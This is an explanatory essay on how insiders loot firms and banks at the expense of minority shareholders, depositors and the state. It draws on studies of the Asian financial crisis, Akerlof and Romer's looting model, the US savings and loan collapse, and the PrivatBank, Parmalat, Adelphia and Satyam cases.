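If the model is right, countries that protected outside owners less should have suffered more. Johnson and his co-authors tested this on the emerging markets open to foreign capital, looking at how far each country's currency depreciated and its stock market fell. Measures of corporate governance explained both outcomes better than the standard macroeconomic measures did. The most important factor was how effectively a country protected minority shareholders.

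The result fits the ranking in the table, but it does not show how much of any country's crash came from theft. There are also few emerging markets to compare, so a handful of them can decide the result. A set of 2001 company ratings that Friedman and his co-authors use covers 25, which they describe as the developing countries open to capital flows. Countries that protect shareholders badly also tend to supervise their banks badly, and a currency can collapse because foreign banks stop renewing loans, regardless of what insiders do to shareholders.

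### Differences between firms

Firms in one country share a currency, a government and a court system, so comparing them removes some of these other explanations. Mitton (2002), in *A Cross-Firm Analysis of the Impact of Corporate Governance*, studied 398 firms in Indonesia, Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. Share prices held up significantly better at firms that seemed to disclose more. He used two signs of good disclosure, an auditor from one of the six big international accounting firms and American depositary receipts, certificates that let investors trade foreign shares in the United States.

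Firms whose outside shareholders held larger blocks also did better, as did firms that stuck to one line of business. A large outside shareholder has more reason to watch insiders, and a firm with many divisions gives insiders more places to move money unseen. Mitton concludes that a firm has some power to prevent expropriation even where the law is inadequate.

Lemmon and Lins (2003), in *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, studied the gap between control and cash-flow rights in 800 firms across eight East Asian countries. In some of these firms, managers had a high level of control but had separated it from their cash-flow rights, for instance through a pyramid. During the crisis, those firms' shares returned 10 to 20 percentage points less than those of other firms.

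The model predicts this result, but only where the law is very weak. An insider with a small stake already takes a lot in good times, and a fall in returns matters little to him. If one insider owns 25 percent of his firm and another owns 40 percent, k is 2, and R falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the outside owners' shares lose 39 percent of their value in the first firm and 42 percent in the second. This is the opposite of what Lemmon and Lins found. If the law is weaker and k is 0.8, the losses are 81 and 67 percent, which matches their finding. The first insider is then already taking so much that a modest increase removes most of what is left.

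So either the obstacles in these countries were weak, with k below 1, or something outside the model hurt the firms with separated control. Debt may have hurt them, or families may have placed their riskier businesses in the firms where they owned least.

Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002), in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, distinguished cash-flow rights from control rights in 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies. Consistent with the basic model, a firm was worth more when its largest shareholder had larger cash-flow rights, and less when that shareholder's control rights exceeded them.

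In Korea in 1997, share prices fell further at firms where the controlling shareholder's voting rights exceeded his cash-flow rights, and less at firms that disclosed more or had larger stakes held by unaffiliated foreign investors. They also fell further at chaebol firms where the controlling family owned a concentrated stake, although a large stake is supposed to restrain the family. Firms that borrowed more from their main banks did worse, and those that could raise money elsewhere did better, so access to credit explains part of the pattern.

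### Guarantees inside Korean groups

Insiders in a chaebol could move value between firms by having one firm guarantee another's loans, without transferring any assets. Joh reports that a few large and better-performing firms typically guaranteed about 80 percent of their group's debt. At the thirty largest chaebols, such guarantees fell from 4.7 times the groups' equity in 1993 to 0.92 times by 1997.

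Suppose a family owns 10 percent of a healthy electronics firm and 60 percent of a failing shipyard. The shipyard cannot repay a loan of $100 million, so the electronics firm, which guaranteed the loan, repays it. If the payment makes the shipyard $100 million more valuable, the family loses $10 million through the electronics firm and gains $60 million through the shipyard. The electronics firm's outside owners lose $90 million. They may also have lost something when the firm gave the guarantee, unless the shipyard paid a fair price for it.

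Such a payment rescues one firm by tunneling from another. Friedman and his co-authors cite the Salim group, which put money from a listed Hong Kong company into a listed Indonesian one. They count this as support for the Indonesian company, but the Hong Kong company's outside shareholders bore part of the cost. In 1999, by contrast, Samsung's chairman, Lee Kun Hee, used some of his personal wealth to pay the debts of the group's car maker, Samsung Motors.

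Guarantees are not always tunneling, because a group that shares risk among its firms can borrow more cheaply, and the firm that pays this year may need help later. The Korean government had also rescued large firms repeatedly since the 1970s, so lenders may have cared more about the size of the group than about the guarantees. But firms in Korean groups sold securities privately to one another at prices that benefited their controlling shareholders, and sharing risk does not require such prices.

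### Theft, or the fear of it?

Fear of theft lowers share prices by itself, so comparing firms' returns during the crisis cannot show how much insiders actually took. But the fear had some basis. In *Tunnelling*, Johnson and colleagues say that the emerging-market crisis produced many instances of looting, in which insiders moved assets out of firms or siphoned off profits to escape creditors, though they do not say how common it was.

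Accounting profits come closer to measuring what insiders took, because they do not depend on what investors expect. Joh examined 4,702 annual observations of listed Korean firms from 1993 to 1997. When the gap between the controlling shareholder's control and his ownership was ten percentage points wider, profits as a share of sales were about 0.2 percentage points lower, after adjusting for debt, size and industry. The effect is small, though less so relative to Korean firms' thin profits. It could reflect bad investments as much as theft, and Joh believes that Korean firms suffered from both. Nearly all of the data come from before the crisis, so the result cannot show that insiders took more once it began.

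Debt complicates the comparisons further. Among Asian firms, Friedman and his co-authors found that those listed on a major American exchange had debt ratios 8 percentage points lower than others, and those with a big international auditor had ratios 3.4 points lower. Diversified firms had ratios 2.5 points higher. Mitton used similar signs of good and bad governance, and a firm with less debt would have come through the crisis better even if every insider had been honest. Researchers can allow for the debt on a firm's balance sheet, but that debt does not include loans the firm has guaranteed for others. Friedman and his co-authors also say they are not confident that their estimates isolate the effect of governance on debt.

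The fast recovery is another reason for doubt. Korean share prices rose strongly in 1999, which would be hard to explain if insiders had permanently taken most of listed firms' assets. The model can account for a rebound, since insiders take less when returns improve and investors pay more for shares once they expect this. But better returns don't bring back what insiders have already taken. The fast recovery therefore suggests that much of the fall in share prices reflected low returns, scarce credit and fear.

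### The size of the losses

A gap of 10 to 20 percentage points matters more after a crash, because it is a larger share of the value that remains. If other firms' shares fell by half, shareholders in firms with separated control were left with 30 to 40 cents on the dollar instead of 50, or 20 to 40 percent less. If other firms' shares fell by 70 percent, they were left with 10 to 20 cents instead of 30, or one-third to two-thirds less. Even with a 20-point gap, the extra loss would have reached nine-tenths of the remaining value only if other firms' shares had fallen by about 78 percent.

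These comparisons miss any increase in theft that affected all firms equally, so total theft may have been greater. They are also averages, and outside owners of some firms may have lost everything. In Russia, according to a Troika Dialog report that Friedman and his co-authors cite, insiders looted most of the banks and companies that collapsed after the 1998 devaluation, leaving nothing for creditors or minority shareholders.

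## Banks looted at the expense of depositors and the state

In the Asian crisis, an insider whose firm could not repay its debts had reason to take more, because its lenders bore the loss. If lenders expect this, they charge higher interest or refuse to lend. Bank depositors usually do neither if a government has promised to repay them when the bank fails. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, showed that such a promise can make it more profitable for owners to ruin a sound bank than to run it well. They call this looting because the owners, like rioters, can destroy far more than they take.

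### When a bank is worth more ruined

Akerlof and Romer compare what a bank is truly worth (V) with the most its owner can pay himself before regulators stop him (M). V is the most he could get by running the bank honestly. He runs it properly unless M exceeds V, in which case he takes M and lets the bank default. His liability is limited to what he has invested, so the guarantor has to cover the remaining losses.

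Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and owes its depositors 90, so its net worth is 10. Regulators require its net worth to be at least 4 percent of its assets. The owner gets a friendly appraiser to value the assets at 125, takes in 30 of new deposits, and pays the 30 to himself.

| | True value before | Books before | True value after | Books after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 125 | 100 | 125 |
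| Deposits | 90 | 90 | 120 | 120 |
| Net worth | 10 | 35 | −20 | 5 |

The books still show the required net worth of 5. When the bank fails, the guarantor has to pay 20. The owner has 30. The bank was worth 10, which is what he would have had if he had been honest.

The true value of the assets had no effect on how much he could take. If B is the value of the assets in the books, he can pay himself up to

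M = 0.96B − 90.

Each extra dollar of false value lets the owner take another 96 cents, as long as depositors keep bringing money. He doesn't need to exaggerate much before looting pays, because a bank's net worth is small compared with its assets. In this example, M exceeds V once he overstates the assets by a little more than 4 percent.

Owning a large stake does not restrain him either. A sole owner takes 30 here, but would take nothing in the first section's model. If outside shareholders owned half the bank, he could get the same 30 by having the bank lend to his own company, which would never repay. The outsiders would lose their entire stake of 5, and the guarantor would still lose 20. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so any further loss falls on someone else.

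Owners who commit this kind of fraud risk prosecution, and Akerlof and Romer subtract the expected cost of prosecution from M. In the example, the owner would stay honest only if he put that cost at 20 or more. American penalties seem to have been lower. *Bank and Thrift Criminal Fraud*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, covers 2,603 people convicted by mid-1992 of major frauds that cost banks and similar institutions more than $11.6 billion. Most of those sent to prison got less than two years, and courts ordered fines and restitution of about $346 million, or 3 percent of the losses.

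### American savings and loan associations

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money to home buyers. When interest rates rose in the 1970s, thrifts still held old mortgages that paid too little. They could pay depositors no more than 5.5 percent while inflation reached 13.3 percent, according to Pontell's *White-Collar Crime and Major Financial Debacles in the United States*. By 1980, the industry's debts exceeded the value of its assets by more than $100 billion, and the federal fund that insured its deposits could not cover the gap.

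Closing the insolvent thrifts would have required tax money, so Congress and the regulators loosened the rules instead. Thrifts could now offer any interest rate, which let them attract as much money as they wanted, and the deposit insurance limit rose from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. The required net worth fell from 5 percent of assets to 3 percent, and a new thrift could start with 0.15 percent. One person could now own an entire thrift, where the rules had once required at least 400 shareholders, none with more than a tenth of the shares.

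New accounting rules directly raised M, the amount owners could pay themselves. In Akerlof and Romer's example, a thrift takes over another whose mortgages have a face value of $4 billion but are worth $3 billion, and which owes depositors $3.8 billion. The buyer pays nothing and becomes $800 million poorer. It could record the $800 million as an asset called goodwill and write it off over forty years, at $20 million a year. It could also book the $1 billion gap between the mortgages' face value and market value as income over seven years, at $143 million a year. After subtracting the goodwill write-off and the real cost of the extra debt, about $80 million a year, the thrift could report $43 million a year in extra profits, which its owners could pay themselves. Thrifts booked $15 billion of goodwill in 1982.

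Loans to property developers served this purpose even better. Suppose a thrift lends a developer $10 million at 20 percent interest. The loan includes $4 million to cover the first two years' interest, and the developer spends the other $6 million on land, a building and his own fee. The thrift pays its depositors 10 percent, so it reports a profit of $1 million a year, which its owner takes. In the third year the developer defaults, and the property sells for $3 million. The thrift still owes its depositors $10 million, so the deposit insurer loses $7 million, while the owner has made $2 million.

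A sound borrower who paid 11 percent would have earned the owner only $200,000 over the same two years. An honest developer would refuse to pay 20 percent, since he intends to repay the loan and wants to borrow again. The owner therefore makes the most money by lending to borrowers who expect to fail. Looting differs in this way from ordinary theft of a firm's profits, which gives the thief a reason to want the firm to be profitable.

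In Texas, developers and thrift owners also inflated the land prices used to justify such loans. In deals involving Empire Savings and Loan, near Dallas, they traded similar parcels back and forth at rising prices, which a friendly appraiser then used as evidence of value. Rules limited how much a thrift could lend to one person, so Empire offered finder's fees to anyone who brought in a new "developer" with a clean financial statement. Some of the buildings that Texas thrifts financed were so bad that their new owners bulldozed them.

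Owners could also trade with their own thrifts. In 1988, the Southmark Corporation gave its thrift, San Jacinto Savings, a group of companies in exchange for real estate. An investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million, and regulators approved the deal. By 1990 it was clear that the companies had negative value.

### Dallas and its empty offices

Akerlof and Romer think looting explains why developers in Dallas kept building offices despite little demand. They compare Dallas with Houston, where construction collapsed as soon as vacancies rose.

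| Year | Built in Dallas/Fort Worth (million sq ft) | Vacant | Built in Houston (million sq ft) | Vacant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 14.9 | 20% | 29.2 | 20% |
| 1985 | 20.0 | 23% | 3.5 | 24% |
| 1986 | 14.1 | 32% | 4.3 | 32% |
| 1987 | 7.3 | 32% | 0.6 | 29% |

In their model, some developers know the real demand for offices and others infer it from the price of land. When looters' loans push up land prices, the others conclude that demand has risen and buy too. If only a tenth of developers know the real demand, the looters' effect on prices is ten times as large as it would be if all of them did. Honest developers and their banks then fail too. In 1987, borrowers were behind on 29 percent of Texas thrifts' real estate loans, and 13 percent of such loans at the more tightly regulated Texas banks had also gone bad.

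In a comment published with the article, the economist Robert Hall objected that this requires honest developers to be incredibly naive. A trade magazine, the *National Real Estate Investor News*, had carried warnings about overbuilding in Dallas since June 1982. Houston also depended much more on oil, so its economy turned down earlier. The comparison shows that someone kept financing empty buildings in Dallas, but it doesn't show that the lenders were stealing.

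### Looting, gambling or bad management?

The usual explanation of the thrift disaster is that owners gambled. Suppose a thrift has assets of 100 and deposits of 100, and its owner puts everything into a project with a 30 percent chance of returning 130 and a 70 percent chance of returning 70. On average the project loses 12. But the owner gains 30 if it succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, since he has no equity in the thrift and the deposit insurer covers the shortfall. On average, he gains 9 and the insurer loses 21.

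A gambler wants to win, so he should still care whether his borrowers can repay, but Akerlof and Romer point out that many thrifts kept no proper loan records and didn't even have borrowers fill in applications. N. Gregory Mankiw replied, in another comment on the article, that gambling with a failing thrift doesn't attract the best managers. He thought the same lenders might have looked brilliant if the price of oil had doubled in 1986 instead of halving. He also noted that a gambler has good reason to loot as well, in case he loses.

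Mankiw and Hall both asked what the owners gained from looting. If looting was the main motive, the owners of failed thrifts should have ended up rich, but Akerlof and Romer give much more evidence of inflated profits than of money reaching the owners. Their account of Empire does not show that its owners gained anything. Looting would lead to careless loans, but incompetence would too.

Mutual thrifts provide better evidence because they legally belonged to their depositors, so no shareholder could drain them. Between 1983 and 1988, 8.1 percent of them failed, compared with 26.8 percent of shareholder-owned thrifts. Akerlof and Romer estimate that if every thrift had cost the insurer as little per dollar of assets as the mutuals did, the cleanup would have cost about $60 billion instead of $140 billion, in 1993 dollars. Both kinds of thrift had the same regulators, so lax supervision alone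 does not explain the gap. But shareholders also profit from gambles that succeed, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap came from looting and how much from gambling.

Estimates of fraud's role vary widely, partly because some count failed thrifts and others count dollars. Fogel (1990), in *Savings and Loan Crisis*, told the Senate that the agency handling failed thrifts suspected that crimes by insiders had contributed to 40 percent of the failures it had investigated. He also cited a rough estimate by the consultants Ely and Co. that "crooks" had caused $5 billion of the $147 billion in losses, or about 3 percent.

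Congress's auditors found evidence of fraud or insider abuse at all 26 failed thrifts they examined. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fraud May Have Big Role in S&L Failures, GAO Says*, these thrifts made up only 9 percent of 284 troubled thrifts but accounted for 57 percent of the insurer's losses on them. Less expensive failures may have involved less fraud.

In 1993 a national commission considered estimates of fraud's share of the net losses that ranged from 3 to 33 percent, and concluded that the share was probably 10 to 15 percent. Pontell complains that the commission gave no data for this figure, and one of its members, Elliott Levitas, dissented because he thought the figure was too low.

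These figures also depend on what counts as a loss from fraud. In the example of the developer's loan, the owner took $2 million and the insurer lost $7 million. The owner's fraud accounts for 29 percent of the loss if only the money he took is counted, but all of it if everything his scheme caused is included. The thrifts on Akerlof and Romer's list of suspected frauds cost a total of $54 billion to resolve, including any losses left over from the 1970s. The commission's 10 to 15 percent is therefore consistent with looting that did much more damage than the looters gained, but it does not prove that this happened.

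The total cost is less disputed. A history by the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, cites an official estimate of $160.1 billion. According to Econlib, taxpayers had paid $124 billion of the cost directly by the end of 2004.

### Chile's dollar loans

A fixed exchange rate let banks in Chile report false profits. The government set the peso at 39 to the dollar in June 1979 to stop inflation, but wages and prices kept rising, and a devaluation became increasingly likely. Peso loans cost about 50 percent a year, and dollar loans from Chilean banks about 20 percent. The banks could borrow dollars abroad at roughly 15 percent because foreign lenders expected the Chilean government to take over the banks' debts if they failed.

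Regulators made banks match their dollar debts with dollar assets, so the banks lent the dollars to Chilean firms, which could then lend them on in pesos. Most large banks belonged to business groups that also owned such firms. Suppose a group's bank borrows $100 million abroad and lends it to a sister company, which lends it out in pesos. After a year the group has earned $50 million and paid $15 million in interest, and its owners can take the remaining $35 million as profit. If the peso then loses half its value, the company's peso loans are worth only $50 million. The company defaults, the bank fails, and the government has to cover the missing $50 million.

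Chilean banks' foreign debt grew tenfold between 1978 and 1982, when the crisis came. The cautious Banco del Estado and the local branches of foreign banks stayed solvent, so the devaluation did not bankrupt every bank. But a company that believed the government's promise of a fixed exchange rate would have borrowed in dollars even without meaning to loot, because dollar loans were much cheaper. Many Chilean firms were already close to bankruptcy and may have been trying to survive. Akerlof and Romer show that a group could have looted its bank this way, but they do not measure how much any group took.

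### PrivatBank

In the case of PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, a court did establish how much two owners took. Ihor Kolomoisky and Hennadiy Bogolyubov were the bank's main shareholders. The government took it over in December 2016, after the two men defied repeated demands to put in more capital and restructure huge portfolios of loans to related parties, according to Euromoney's *EEMEA*. Komersant's *Kolomoisky and Boholyubov lose $2 billion lawsuit in London* puts the capital shortfall the state then had to fill at $5.5 billion.

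The bank sued its former owners in London in 2017. A judge initially dismissed the claim, but it later went to trial, and in July 2025 the High Court found that the two men had misappropriated almost $2 billion. According to the bank's lawyers, Hogan Lovells, the judgment describes a "highly complex loan recycling scheme" that used sham transactions and moved dollars out of Ukraine.

A bank's owner can hide a theft by having the bank make new loans to repay old ones. In a hypothetical case, a bank lends $100 million to a company that its owner secretly controls, and the company sends the money abroad. When the loan and $10 million in interest fall due, the bank lends $110 million to a second company he secretly controls. That company passes the money to the first, which repays the bank. The books now show that the first borrower paid in full and on time, but the bank has recovered none of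 its money, and the owner's companies owe it $110 million. The owner can repeat this for as long as depositors supply the cash.

In their appeal, the former owners argued that they had already returned the stolen money through repayments of this kind, using the proceeds of further frauds against the same bank. Interfax-Ukraine's *London court rejects PrivatBank ex-owners' appeal against $3 bln judgment* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal rejected this argument in May 2026. The former owners owe the bank $1.762 billion in damages, or more than $3 billion including interest and costs.

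The damages equal about a third of the shortfall that the state filled. The rest could have come from bad lending, from theft that the lawsuit did not cover, or from the need to restore a normal capital buffer on top of replacing the losses. The PrivatBank case is therefore evidence that owners can take enough to leave the state covering losses, but not that they took the full $5.5 billion.

The state's money kept PrivatBank open, and in April 2026 the bank held 22.3 percent of all assets in Ukraine's banking sector. Ukrainian police arrested Kolomoisky on fraud charges in 2023, and he stayed in jail instead of posting bail, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's PrivatBank wins $1.9 billion fraud case against former owner Kolomoisky*. The UK Supreme Court has since refused to hear a further appeal in the London case. УНН's *Коломойський і Боголюбов програли остаточно* (2026) reports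 that the bank is preparing to enforce the judgment against Kolomoisky's and Bogolyubov's assets, which a court froze in 2017. Even if the bank collects the full $3 billion, it will recover only a little over half of what the state put in.

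## Parmalat, Adelphia and Satyam

Parmalat was an Italian dairy company, Adelphia an American cable television company and Satyam an Indian software company. Their investors had no state guarantee of the kind that lets bank depositors ignore what the owners are doing. All three companies had listed shares, outside auditors and a securities regulator, but their insiders got around these obstacles by falsifying the accounts. Shareholders can't vote against a deal or sue over a theft they don't know about, so false accounts can keep k, the strength of the obstacles to tunneling, low even where the law is strict. False accounts also let a failing company keep borrowing, so investors can lose far more than the insiders take.

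### How Parmalat hid its losses

Calisto Tanzi founded Parmalat in 1961 and built it on milk that keeps for months without refrigeration. He controlled about 51 percent of the listed parent through a family company. *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement* (Ferrarini and Giudici, 2005) traces his family's use of Parmalat's money back to the 1980s. Tanzi had bought a television channel and guaranteed its debts, and when it went bankrupt, Parmalat paid. The family also owned a travel business, run by Tanzi's daughter, that had sales of about €550 million and made heavy losses.

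The board was not independent enough to object. In 2003, eight of its thirteen directors were executives, including Tanzi and three of his relatives. Fausto Tonna, the finance chief, sat on the three-member audit committee. Luciano Silingardi, whom Parmalat called independent, had been Tanzi's friend since school and later became his accountant.

The SEC, the American securities regulator, sued Parmalat because it had sold more than $1 billion of bonds in the United States. The SEC's *First Amended Complaint* describes how managers moved uncollectible customer bills to shell companies, which carried them at full value. If a subsidiary lost money on exchange rates, a shell company invented a currency contract with a matching gain. Gumbel's *How It Went Sour* adds that Parmalat borrowed against fictitious and duplicate invoices. The company also claimed to supply Cuba with $1.3 billion worth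 of milk powder from Singapore, enough to give everyone on the island 60 gallons of milk a year.

Italy required listed companies to change auditors after nine years, a rule meant to prevent fraud, so Grant Thornton had to hand over Parmalat's audit to Deloitte in 1999. According to allegations that Ferrarini and Giudici report, two Grant Thornton partners knew about the fraud and feared that Deloitte would discover it, so they suggested moving the fictitious assets to a new company in the Cayman Islands, which Grant Thornton could go on auditing. That company, Bonlat, became Parmalat's most important shell company. It started in 1998 with about €1.5 billion of nonexistent assets and had €8.6 billion of unsubstantiated ones by September 2003.

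### The letter from Bank of America

At the end of 2002, Bonlat's books showed €3.95 billion in cash and securities in a Bank of America account in New York that did not exist. According to the SEC, Bonlat's auditors relied on a forged confirmation, a letter in which a bank tells an auditor how much a client has on deposit. Just Food reported at the time that the forger had apparently used a scanner to copy the bank's logo.

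A bank confirmation is good evidence only if the auditor and the bank write to each other directly. Former Parmalat finance officials told magistrates that Grant Thornton had sent its requests for financial information through Parmalat's internal mail, according to a summary of an article in The Economist. If so, the people who had invented the money could have intercepted the requests and forged the replies. Grant Thornton said it was also a victim of the fraud.

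Deloitte was responsible for the group's accounts as a whole, but it seems never to have asked how Grant Thornton had checked the Bonlat account. Italian auditing standards required more, and a Milan court had held in 1999 that a group's main auditor must examine the procedures and documents of any other auditor it relies on.

Deloitte's staff abroad had doubts about Parmalat. Esteban Pedro Villar, an accountant in Buenos Aires, filed a warning about Parmalat's Latin American business at the end of 1999 and questioned the company's executives. Tonna told Deloitte's Milan partner that he was dismissing the Argentine office, and the partner told Villar to consult him before contacting Parmalat again. In March 2003, Deloitte's Malta office questioned a $7 billion transfer within the group that turned out to be fictitious. Deloitte says it behaved properly and that investigators began looking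 at Parmalat only after its Italian firm pointed out irregularities.

Investors had a clue in Parmalat's published accounts, which showed more than €3 billion in cash even though the company kept borrowing. In December 2002, an analyst at the investment bank Merrill Lynch calculated that Parmalat paid about 0.9 percentage points more on its debt than it earned on its cash, which would have cost it roughly €30 million a year. She recommended selling the shares, but none of the other analysts who posted reports on the Italian exchange's website over the next eleven months did. Some analysts thought the borrowing made sense for tax reasons.

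The share price nevertheless fell 45 percent between November 2002 and February 2003. Parmalat complained to Consob, Italy's securities regulator, that people were manipulating its shares, and mentioned that investment banks were privately calling its reports false. Consob began to investigate. According to the Corte di Cassazione's *Cassazione penale sez. V 20 luglio 2011* (2011), the company's leaders were still threatening to sue their critics on 12 November 2003.

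Parmalat failed to repay a €150 million bond on 8 December. The next day, Tanzi's son told a New York investment firm that the cash did not exist. Consob had Grant Thornton ask Bank of America about the Bonlat account, and the bank replied that the letter confirming the account was a forgery. Parmalat admitted this on 19 December and filed for bankruptcy on the 24th. The bank took only days to answer, but Parmalat had already run out of money by the time it was asked.

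### How much did the Tanzi family take?

Parmalat had reported debts of €6.4 billion but owed at least €14.3 billion. Ferrarini and Giudici cite a first analysis by the administrator who took over the company, showing how the group used €14.2 billion between 1990 and its collapse. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total.

| Use of the money | Billion euros | Share of total |
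|---|---|---|
| Interest and fees | 5.3 | 37% |
| Acquisitions | 3.8 | 27% |
| Unknown transactions | 2.3 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.8 | 20% |

The SEC traced about €350 million to Tanzi family businesses between 1997 and 2003, or 2.5 percent of the total. Tanzi admitted to about €500 million, according to Time (2004). Magistrates alleged $1.7 billion (about €1.3 billion), or 9 percent. If all the money in the unknown transactions had gone to the family, the share would be 16 percent.

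Investigators suspected that much of the missing money had covered losses. Just Food reported that Tonna put these at €350 million to €450 million a year or more from the mid-1990s to 2001, while Parmalat was announcing profits. But according to the administrator's analysis, operations brought in €1.1 billion over the whole period. The two accounts are consistent if Tonna's losses were mostly interest. Interest and fees averaged almost €380 million a year, about the size of the losses he described.

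Parmalat therefore lost money largely because it had borrowed so much, and some of that borrowing had paid for the family's other businesses. If a company borrows €100 million in 1990 to cover a theft, and borrows more each year to pay the 6 percent interest, it owes about €213 million by 2003. The table would count the extra €113 million as interest, even though the theft caused it. The family was thus responsible for more of the loss than the amount it took, but nobody can say how much more without knowing when and why Parmalat took on each debt.

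The SEC's annual figures show that the payments fell from €31 million in 1997 to €6 million in 2000, then rose to €88 million in 2001 and €161 million in 2002. By the end of 2002, Bonlat's fictitious assets far exceeded the net worth that Parmalat reported, so the group was insolvent. Tanzi's 51 percent stake no longer gave him a reason to restrain himself, because shares in an insolvent company are worth nothing once the insolvency is known. The payments may also have risen simply because the family's travel business needed more cash in those years.

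### What Parmalat's investors got back

The administrator, Enrico Bondi, kept the dairies running and gave creditors shares in a new company. A presentation by Parmalat (2005) puts the creditors' admitted claims at €19.8 billion. The new company was worth €4.8 billion when its shares began trading in October 2005, according to The Irish Times' *Parmalat shares make confident return*. That is about 24 cents for each euro of claims, although creditors of different subsidiaries recovered different amounts. Some claims may also count the same debt twice, because companies in the group had guaranteed one another's loans.

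The old shareholders ranked behind all of these creditors. The old company's market value was a little over €1.6 billion before the scandal broke, so the outsiders' 49 percent was worth about €0.8 billion. They lost nearly all of that, but the share price had depended on false accounts. Parmalat had reported a net worth of €2.1 billion when it had a deficit of about €11.2 billion. Lenders and bondholders, who had supplied the missing money, bore most of the losses.

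Bank of America agreed to pay $100 million to settle with Parmalat, according to JURIST's *Parmalat and Bank of America reach $100 million settlement* (2009). One of its Milan bankers had confessed to taking more than $20 million in kickbacks from Parmalat, though the bank denies helping to disguise the company's condition. An Italian court ordered the convicted insiders to pay Parmalat €2 billion. Blitz Quotidiano's *Parmalat due miliardi di danni da versare subito per il crac* reports that they also owed about 35,000 investors 5 percent of the face value of their shares and bonds, roughly €30 million in all, though payment depended on finding the money.

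A Milan court sentenced Tanzi to 10 years in prison, and he later received an 18-year sentence over the bankruptcy. He served just over two years before moving to house arrest, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents investors. Silingardi, the nominally independent director, received a six-year sentence at trial.

### Adelphia's shared credit

The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that John Rigas overdrew his bank account to buy the cable franchise in Coudersport, Pennsylvania, for $300 in 1952. By 2002, his company Adelphia was the sixth-largest cable operator in the United States. He and his three sons still controlled it and also owned private businesses.

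Adelphia's subsidiaries shared credit lines with some of these businesses, an arrangement called co-borrowing. Adelphia was liable for much of what the family borrowed. Suppose the family draws $100 million from a shared line to buy Adelphia shares. If the shares rise to $150 million, the family can sell them, repay the loan and keep $50 million. If they fall to $20 million and the family has nothing else, Adelphia has to repay the other $80 million. Adelphia's outside shareholders bear much of the risk of the family's purchase and get none of the profit from it.

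The same arrangement could make the company look stronger than it was. If the family borrowed $100 million on Adelphia's credit and used it to buy new Adelphia shares, the company's accounts would show $100 million of new equity. But Adelphia would have to repay the loan if the family could not.

In May 2002, Next TV's *Adelphia* reported that the family owed $3.1 billion, which it had used to buy cable systems and Adelphia's own securities. Adelphia said it was liable for $2.5 billion of that debt, up from the $1.6 billion it had announced earlier that month. The family agreed to hand over $1 billion in Adelphia securities, but these were poor protection because their value fell whenever investors learned how much the company owed.

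The debt overstates what the family took, because the cable systems it bought had value. The clearer diversions were smaller. Next TV's *Adelphia Outlines Rigas Family Deals* describes cash moving from Adelphia to family businesses, including a professional hockey team, a furniture store and two film companies. Prosecutors accused Rigas of taking $13 million to build a golf course, according to the Herald-Standard's *Founder of bankrupt Adelphia two of his sons arrested*.

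The SEC alleged that the Rigas family and two other executives kept $2.3 billion of bank debt out of Adelphia's accounts between mid-1999 and the end of 2001 by moving it to the books of family companies. Investors had some warning. Next TV's *Where the Rigases went wrong* notes that Adelphia had disclosed parts of the debt in earlier filings, though perhaps not clearly. The banks knew more, since they had arranged the shared credit lines. According to the Los Angeles Times (2003), Adelphia's bondholders later complained that these banks had offered up to $5.6 billion without judging whether the borrowers could repay it. A bank that could collect from Adelphia had less reason to check how the family used the money.

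In March 2002, Adelphia disclosed the loans it had guaranteed for a family partnership. Its shares fell 18 percent in a day, to $16.70, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adelphia Hit by Off-Sheet Debt Report*. The company filed for bankruptcy in June. A jury convicted John Rigas and his son Timothy of fraud in 2004, and both went to prison.

### Satyam's invented cash

On 7 January 2009, Satyam's chairman, B. Ramalinga Raju, confessed in a letter that much of the company's money did not exist. The balance sheet showed more than $1 billion in cash, but the company had $66 million, according to SEC Actions' *Riding a Tiger*. The SEC later alleged that senior managers had created over 6,000 false invoices and scores of false bank statements to make it look as if customers had paid them.

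A company that invents profits also has to falsify its balance sheet to match. If it earns $30 million and reports $100 million, it can add the other $70 million to its reported cash. After five such years, its reported cash includes $350 million that doesn't exist. Reporting honest profits from then on would not close the gap, and any sudden correction would reveal it. Raju wrote that it was "like riding a tiger, not knowing how to get off without being eaten".

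Raju and Satyam's other founders held only a small part of its shares. In the basic model, a small stake encourages an insider to take more. Raju said the small stake mattered because another company might have bought Satyam if it had reported its poor results, and would then have discovered the fraud. The threat of a takeover therefore gave him another reason to lie, although it ought to discipline managers.

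In December 2008, Satyam announced that it would buy two property and construction companies, both called Maytas, that had ties to Raju's family. Investors saw this as self-dealing with their cash and objected so strongly that Satyam dropped the plan. Raju later wrote in his letter that the deal was his last attempt to hide the missing cash. Satyam would have acquired real assets to replace its fictitious ones, and the family could have waited for a payment that Satyam had no means of making.

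How much Raju and his associates took is disputed. If a company records a fake invoice and then a fake bank deposit to match, no money is missing, because no customer ever paid. But a false bank statement can also hide a real withdrawal, and Raju had a strong reason to describe the fraud as exaggeration rather than theft. Insiders can also profit from invented earnings without taking the company's money, by selling their shares at the inflated price or borrowing against them. Their gain then comes from outside investors or lenders.

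India's government took control of Satyam soon after the confession and appointed a new board. An outsourcing business can lose its staff and customers within months, so speed mattered more than it would have for a company that owned oil fields. Tech Mahindra, another Indian software company, later bought Satyam. Satyam's shareholders lost heavily, but unlike Parmalat's, they still owned part of a working business. In 2015, a court sentenced Raju to seven years in prison, but he got bail while he appealed.

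### Why the auditors did not ask

A bank balance is one of the easiest figures in a company's accounts to verify, because the bank knows the balance and usually has no reason to lie about it. Mittelstaedt, a commentator quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, thought Parmalat's auditors should at the very least have spoken to Bank of America.

At Parmalat, one direct question exposed the forgery within days, but the fraud at Satyam ended only when Raju confessed. India's securities regulator found that Satyam's auditors, affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers, had repeatedly failed to verify the accounts between 2000 and 2008, according to BloombergQuint's *The undoing of Price Waterhouse in the Satyam scam case*.

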